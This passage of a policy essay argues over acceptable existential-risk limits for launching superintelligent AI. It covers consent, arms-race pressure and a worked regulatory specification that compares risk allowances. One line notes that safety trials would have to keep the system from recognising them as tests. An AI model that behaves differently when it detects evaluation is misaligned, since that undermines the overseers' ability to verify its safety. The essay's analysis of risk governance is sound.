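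Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits mainly to set capability thresholds. A regulator could choose the highest acceptable chance of a biological attack, work out how much help from a model would push the risk above that limit, and require safeguards before a model becomes that helpful. They think risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a launch decision. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that its risk was acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates.

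### Whether urgent needs weaken the limits

Khlaaf and Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and safety organisations use a supposed arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify looser safety standards, especially for military AI. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped create modern risk analysis during the arms race with the Soviet Union. Starr recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of one death per 10,000 people a year, and a design target of one per 100 million. He also thought that in a democracy a technical expert's role ends with measuring the risk.

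One worry about the time-of-perils argument is that it asks people to accept more danger because of an urgent need. There is some evidence that such pressure works. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* reports that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition grew.

A looser limit isn't always a mistake, though. If humanity faced a 1% yearly chance of extinction, waiting a century to meet a stricter limit would probably be fatal. Khlaaf and Myers West's warning is more convincing as a rule that the company that wants to launch shouldn't judge whether a looser limit is needed.

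### Who may accept the risk for everyone

Häggström compares AI companies to a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers, he writes, while Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports that Russell makes a similar charge.

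Doctors need a patient's informed consent, but the rule is hard to extend to a whole population. Giving everyone a veto would amount to a ban, and letting a majority decide would expose the others to a risk they hadn't agreed to. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson therefore thinks that majority approval shouldn't be called informed consent. Häggström accepts the difficulty and asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. He cites polls suggesting that most people in the West want to slow the race to superintelligence.

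Supporters of building AI reply that not building it also imposes risks on people who haven't agreed to them. In a passage Häggström quotes, Bostrom writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since disease and ageing would keep killing people. A reader of Häggström's blog added that people made most decisions in history without a vote, and that a 99% chance of thousand-year lives for everyone would be worth a 1% risk of extinction. Häggström thinks it takes a great deal of wishful thinking to put the risk at 1%, or even 20%, under present circumstances.

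The reply shows that no option has everyone's consent, so consent can't decide the matter by itself. But there is a good reason to treat waiting as the default while people deliberate, because they can still vote to launch next year but can't reverse a failed launch. This reason weakens as the delay gets longer, since some of the people who would have voted to launch die before they get the choice.

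A vote would also have to cover the total risk. If people approved 100 systems separately, each with a 0.01% risk, each risk would look trivial, but nobody would have agreed to the combined risk of about 1%.

### One specification, worked out twice

Suppose a developer wants approval for the first superintelligent system. A regulator writes one specification that accepts the time-of-perils argument and another that doesn't.

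In the first version, the background risk is 0.1% a year, safety work removes 10% of the remaining danger each year, and the developer promises that existential risk will fall to 0.001% a year after the launch. The formula (*r* − *s*)/(*r* + λ) gives a total limit of about 1%. In the second version, the system gets no credit for removing other dangers. The formula gives zero, which no verifier could certify, so the regulator takes the 0.001% proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues and uses it as a one-time limit. Both versions reserve half of the total for routes missing from the world model and a fifth for other AI systems and interactions.

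| Clause | With the allowance | Without it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk of the transition | 1% | 0.001% | With the allowance: background risk, pace of safety work, lasting safety. Without it: public agreement that the risk is negligible |
| Reserve for routes the world model omits | 0.5% | 0.0005% | Determined attempts by outsiders to find missing routes |
| Reserve for other AI systems and interactions | 0.2% | 0.0002% | A list of other systems, and tests of several systems together |
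| Limit the developer must prove for this system | 0.3% | 0.0003% | A proof that relies on the world model |
| Yearly limit after launch | 0.001% from all dangers | 0.00001% from this system | With the allowance: forecasts of war, pandemics and other threats. Without it: monitoring of this system |

The first four limits differ by a factor of a thousand. With the allowance, the yearly limit also has to include nuclear war and engineered pandemics, because removing those dangers is the reason for accepting the 1%. If AI only halved the yearly risk, the total allowance would fall to about 0.5%. The regulator couldn't know before the launch how far the yearly risk would fall, so it would have to rely on a forecast.

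The allowance is also sensitive to the background risk. If that risk is the superforecasters' 0.008% a year, the total limit falls from 1% to about 0.07%, and this system's share falls to about 0.02%. The version without the allowance doesn't change, because it doesn't use the background risk. Other benefits, such as longer lives, might justify a further allowance, but the developer would have to argue for it separately.

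Either limit would be very hard to establish by testing alone. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.3%, researchers would need about 1,000 independent trials without a failure, and for 0.0003% they would need about a million. The trials would also have to resemble the real launch without the system being able to recognise them as tests.

The reserve for missing routes is no easier to justify. If a missing route would lead to catastrophe one time in ten, then in the first version the regulator would need to be 95% sure that the world model omitted no such route, and in the second, 99.995% sure. Even 95% would be hard to defend for a system that nobody fully understands.

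The executives quoted alongside Russell put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI at 10% to 25%, at least ten times the more permissive limit. Experts give lower estimates, with a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

A regulator who accepted the time-of-perils argument could rely less on forecasts by releasing the risk allowance in stages. It might first allow the developer a 0.05% risk for a weaker system that only designs vaccines and pathogen detectors. If countries then detected new diseases faster and contained outbreaks better, the regulator would have some evidence that AI lowers the background risk, and could consider a larger share of the allowance for the next system. If they didn't, the regulator would have learned this after allowing only a twentieth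 of the full risk.
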